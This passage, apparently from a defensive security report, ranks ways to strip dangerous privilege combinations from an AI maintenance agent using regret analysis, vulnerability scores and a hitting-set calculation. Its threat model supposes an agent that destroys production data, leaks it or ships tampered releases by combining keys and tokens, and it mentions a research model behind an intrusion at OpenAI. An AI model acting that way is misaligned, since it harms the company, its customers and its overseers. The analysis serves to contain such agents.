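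The handbook also lists shared features that might make components fail together: design, manufacturer, environment, maintenance, or conditions of use. Two sandboxes that rely on the same operating system kernel share a design. Two network filters share maintenance if one engineer copies the same list of permitted addresses into both. Buying from two suppliers may not be enough, since the NRC points out that a different manufacturer doesn't necessarily mean a different design. In 1998, pumps driven by electric motors and others driven by steam turbines failed from the same cause at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee. Both types had similar packing, the material that seals a pump's shaft.

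A failure rate from past accidents with equipment such as pumps could be too low here, because a capable agent might look for the single flaw that defeats every barrier at once. For a worst-case ranking, it is safer to count two barriers as one whenever a single flaw, credential or mistake would defeat both. By this rule, the cloud provider's permission check and the container's isolation count as two because they run on different machines under different administrators, but only if the host has no key that the provider would accept for the same data.

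### Expected loss and minimax regret

Some teams prefer to calculate what each choice would cost the company. The table does this for three choices over a year, in the same units as before. It again uses invented figures, 500 ($5 million) for an attack on production data and 2,000 ($20 million) for a tampered release.

| Choice | Nothing goes wrong | The agent harms production data | The agent ships a tampered release | Largest regret |
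|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all six privileges | 0 | 500 | 2,000 | 1,991 |
| Remove K and P | 4 | 4 | 2,004 | 1,995 |
| Remove K, P and W | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

*Expected loss* needs a probability for each column. A team that doesn't have one can instead calculate how high the probability must be for a fix to pay for itself. Removing W as well as K and P costs another 5 a year and prevents a loss of 2,000, so on average it pays for itself if the yearly chance of a tampered release is above 5 in 2,000, or 1 in 400. By the 3/n rule for clean test runs, showing that the chance is lower would take about 1,200 years of clean operation by one agent, or 12 years by a hundred agents. The company can't show this, so it has no good grounds for saving the 5.

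Expected loss works well for frequent, recoverable harms such as broken builds. It misleads when a loss could ruin the company, because it treats a guaranteed loss of 5 as equal to a 1 in 400 chance of losing 2,000. It also misleads when someone picks the probability to justify a decision they have already made.

*Minimax* needs no probabilities. A company that follows it picks the option whose largest possible loss is smallest, which here means removing K, P and W. It works poorly if some disaster is outside the company's control. Suppose the cloud provider might suffer a breach that costs the company 3,000 whatever the agent holds. The largest losses are then 3,000, 3,004 and 3,009, so a company following minimax would keep all six privileges.

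*Minimax regret* avoids that mistake. The regret of a choice is the difference between its cost and the cost of the best choice for what happened. If the agent ships a tampered release, keeping all six privileges costs 2,000 and the best choice costs 9, so the regret of keeping them all is 1,991. The company picks the choice with the smallest maximum regret. An unavoidable loss cancels out because it adds the same amount to the cost of every choice. Removing K, P and W therefore still has the smallest maximum regret.

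Regret can mislead a company that has time for only a partial fix. Removing K and P protects the production data, but its largest regret is slightly higher than that of doing nothing, because the company pays 4 and could still ship a tampered release. A manager who read only the last column would conclude that a partial fix is worse than none. The three ordered questions avoid this problem because a team that has removed K and P moves on to the remaining outcome. Regret also depends on which choices are listed, so adding one that nobody intends to take can change which one ranks first.

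### Scores for single flaws

Many security teams already rank their work with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each software flaw a severity score from 0 to 10. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), published by FIRST, the non-profit that owns CVSS, warns that the base score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), also states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk."

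The scores come from expert opinion. FIRST sorted about 15 million possible descriptions of a flaw into 270 groups, asked experts which of two groups was more severe, and used their answers to rank the groups with a method for rating chess players. It set the boundaries between low, medium, high and critical by averaging five volunteers' choices. Experts would therefore probably consider a flaw that scores 8 worse than one that scores 6, but the scores don't measure money lost or records stolen.

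CVSS rates flaws one at a time. FIRST allows an analyst to score a chain of flaws by combining the easiest way in with the worst result. In its example, a remote flaw with limited effects leads to a local flaw that gives full control. But this guidance is optional, and the analyst has to find the chain first. CVSS is even less useful for the maintenance agent's main combinations, which may contain no flaw to score because the live key and the open connection both work as intended.

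Official practice also differs on what to do when information is missing. In one of FIRST's examples, a flaw reveals an administrator's password to anyone on the internet. FIRST tells analysts to count only the loss of confidentiality, because they don't know whether the attacker has anywhere to use the password. NVD instead assumes the worst when a supplier gives no details of a flaw, and scores it 10. FIRST's rule can hide a dangerous combination, because the login page that accepts the password may appear in someone else's report. An NVD score of 10 can mean either that a flaw is known to be catastrophic or that the supplier gave no details.

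OWASP has adapted CVSS to agents in its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). It released version 0.8 in March 2026, as Huang reported in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026). The formula is

score = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × t) × m

B is the flaw's CVSS score. F is the sum of the agent's scores on ten properties, such as autonomy, memory and access to tools, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The multiplier t is 1 for a flaw already under attack, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it and 0.5 if it is only theoretical. The multiplier m is 1 if the agent has weak mitigations or none, and 0.67 if it has strong ones.

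In OWASP's example of an agent that keeps an administrator's credentials from an earlier session, B is 8.7 and F is 8, which gives a score of 9.7 without mitigations. If the operator replaces the agent's broad tools with tightly limited ones, F falls by 0.5 and the score falls only to 9.6, unless the analyst also lowers B because the flaw now does less damage. A change that could break several combinations would therefore barely affect the ranking. Strong mitigations would lower the score to 6.5, a limit OWASP calls provisional and sets because it assumes that some risk from an agent always remains. That assumption is reasonable for filters and monitoring, but it is too pessimistic when the risk came from a credential that no longer exists.

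AIVSS is more useful for choosing the type of fix. A minor flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1 can reach an AIVSS score of 7.1 in a powerful agent. In such cases, OWASP advises operators to limit the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of concentrating on the flaw. It also warns against averaging scores or ranking findings by decimals within a band, because the gap between 5 and 6 may not mean the same as the gap between 9 and 10. This also casts some doubt on a formula that adds and multiplies these numbers. OWASP is also drafting a companion method based on decision trees, which would be closer to the three ordered questions.

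Some vendors score combinations of problems. *AI Agent Toxic Combinations* (Aman A., 2026), written for Obsidian Security, rates an agent as critical if it has three medium problems at once: anyone can use it, it runs on its creator's administrator credentials, and it can read sensitive data. The article gives no data for its ratings, and "medium times medium" has no defined result. Looking for the worst combination on each agent is still a better start than sorting a list of separate findings.

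### The cheapest complete set of changes

Once the team has the list of minimal dangerous combinations, choosing what to remove is a *hitting-set problem*. A hitting set contains at least one member of every group on a list. Here each group is a combination C, and the team wants the cheapest set H that touches them all:

minimise the total cost of H, such that H ∩ C ≠ ∅ for every C

where ∩ means the members in both sets and ∅ is the empty set. The maintenance agent's ten combinations are K, RP, KE, KW, RPE, RPW, WT, RPT, ETK and ETRP. The answer follows in a few steps:

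1. K is a dangerous combination by itself, so K has to go, at a cost of 3.
2. Breaking RP requires removing R or P. P is cheaper, at 1.
3. Breaking WT requires removing W or T. W is cheaper, at 5.
4. The other seven combinations each contain K or P, so nothing more is necessary.

The complete set with the lowest total score is therefore K, P and W, at 9. Egress (E) isn't in it, although people often think of closing the network first. Every combination that contains E also contains K or RP, which the team has to break anyway.

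If the company can't spend 9 at once, it can compare the partial choices in the table. The table leaves out any choice that a cheaper one matches or beats.

| Privileges removed | Cost | Combinations left | Outcomes still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | All four |
| K and P | 4 | 1 | Tampered release |
| P and W | 6 | 3 | Destruction, disclosure and copies elsewhere |
| T | 8 | 6 | Destruction and disclosure |
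| K, P and W | 9 | 0 | None |

Removing K and P breaks nine of the ten combinations for less than half the full cost. The remaining combination, WT, lets the agent ship tampered software to every customer. If the company ranks that outcome worst, it should remove P and W first, at a cost of 6, even though this leaves three combinations. The number of combinations depends partly on how many routes lead to each outcome and has little to do with how much harm the outcome does.

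A table like this is a *Pareto frontier*, a list of choices where improving one thing means giving up another. *Optimal security hardening* also presents its results this way and lets the reader weigh security against cost. This is useful when a company's engineers and lawyers disagree about which outcome is worst, because they can see what each view implies before they decide. Both sides' first steps also lead to the same complete set of fixes.

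The team can "remove W" and still let the agent fix bugs by giving it a token that only lets it propose changes, which an engineer approves in the morning. This token breaks WT if the test pipelines can't publish, but it leaves KW and RPW, so the team still needs to remove K and P. If the company starts by removing P and issuing this narrower token, four combinations remain instead of three: K, KE, KW and ETK.

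Researchers have studied similar problems in ordinary networks since around 2003, when, according to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, work began on the cheapest way to remove an attacker's routes through a network. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) reports that such problems, which usually involve a limited budget, are often too hard to solve exactly. Some researchers treat them as a game against an attacker who adapts to each defence. The minimum hitting set is also hard to find in large cases, though not with only six privileges.

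A common shortcut for a long inventory is to keep removing whichever privilege breaks the most combinations per unit of cost. With the costs above, this selects P, then K, then W, which happens to be the best answer, but it can fail with other costs. For example, if removing T cost 5.5, removing T alone would be the lowest-cost way to prevent tampered releases. A team using the shortcut for that outcome would instead remove P first, because that breaks one combination for only 1, and then W, for a total of 6.

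### Varying the invented costs

The total of 9 is unreliable because it rests on six guesses, but the team can change the guesses and see whether the choice of what to fix first changes too.

The easiest complete set of removals always includes K, however hard K is to remove, because no other removal breaks that combination. It never includes E. The team still has to choose between R and P, and between W and T. Each choice depends on which of the two is easier to remove, so the team doesn't need exact figures.

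Suppose each of these four costs could be half the estimate, equal to it or double it, which gives 81 cases. The set of K, P and W is cheapest, or tied for cheapest, in 48 of them. In the other 33, T replaces W (24 cases), R replaces P (6) or both happen (3). K is in the cheapest set every time, so the team can start on the live key immediately and ask its engineers whether they would rather approve the agent's proposals every morning or do without its toolchain.

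The order of the fixes changes more easily than the final set. If removing T cost 5.5, a company that ranked tampered releases worst would save a little at first by removing T. It would then still need to remove K and P, for a total of 9.5, whereas removing K, P and W would have cost 9. Planning each step separately can therefore make the whole programme more expensive.

The rules behind the combinations are guesses too, and the team can vary them in the same way. If a write token alone were enough to tamper with a release, or if the build cache gave the agent a route out, K, P and W would still be the complete set that loses the least work. The calculation assumes that these losses can be added together, but that might be wrong, since an agent without both its key and its write token may fix too few bugs to be worth running.

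### Accepting the risk that remains

Breaking all ten combinations doesn't make the agent completely safe. An engineer might approve a harmful change, the analyst might have missed a rule, or the container's isolation might fail. Somebody has to decide whether to run the agent despite these risks.

That decision should belong to a person who is accountable for the possible loss and has the authority to stop the agent. For customer data, this is more likely to be an executive than the engineers who want their bugs fixed overnight. Aman A. describes agents that keep running on administrator credentials after their creators have left the company. Nobody can accept the risk of such an agent on the company's behalf, and Aman A. suggests disabling it until it has a new owner.

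A useful record of acceptance includes the outcome, the barriers that remain, who accepted it and when the acceptance expires. The expiry date matters because conditions can change without any single change prompting someone to reopen the decision. OpenAI observed after the Hugging Face intrusion that security gaps often come from several apparently unrelated changes made over days or weeks.

The owner may later want to relax an assumption. OWASP's sensible default is to treat mitigations as weak or absent until someone demonstrates that they work under real conditions. For the maintenance agent's new key, a refused attempt to delete dummy data would be better evidence than months without an incident.

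If the team confirmed that no other program on the build server holds a production key, four combinations would disappear, but K, P and W would still be the complete set with the lowest total, at 9. Confirming this would reduce the harm from a container isolation failure without changing what to fix first. Checking whether the test pipelines can publish is more urgent. If they can, a token that only proposes changes doesn't prevent a tampered release, and the company must either take the publishing credentials out of those pipelines or remove T, which raises the total to 12.

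The right decision is to withhold a task from the agent when the work requires a dangerous combination of privileges, the outcome is severe and irreversible, and the only remaining safeguard is the model's good behaviour. Suppose the company wants the maintenance agent to purge old customer records from both the database and its backups. This requires a key that can delete data in both, so the agent couldn't do the job with a narrower key. The agent could instead write the deletion script and test it on invented data, leaving an engineer to run it.

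Withholding can be temporary. In July 2026 OpenAI blocked all runs of ExploitGym, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the intrusion. OpenAI decides separately for each workload, including lower-risk cybersecurity tests, whether a model may run again and with what limits on its environment, network access and prompts. An operator could do the same before an incident by keeping every new task switched off until someone has checked it against the list of combinations.
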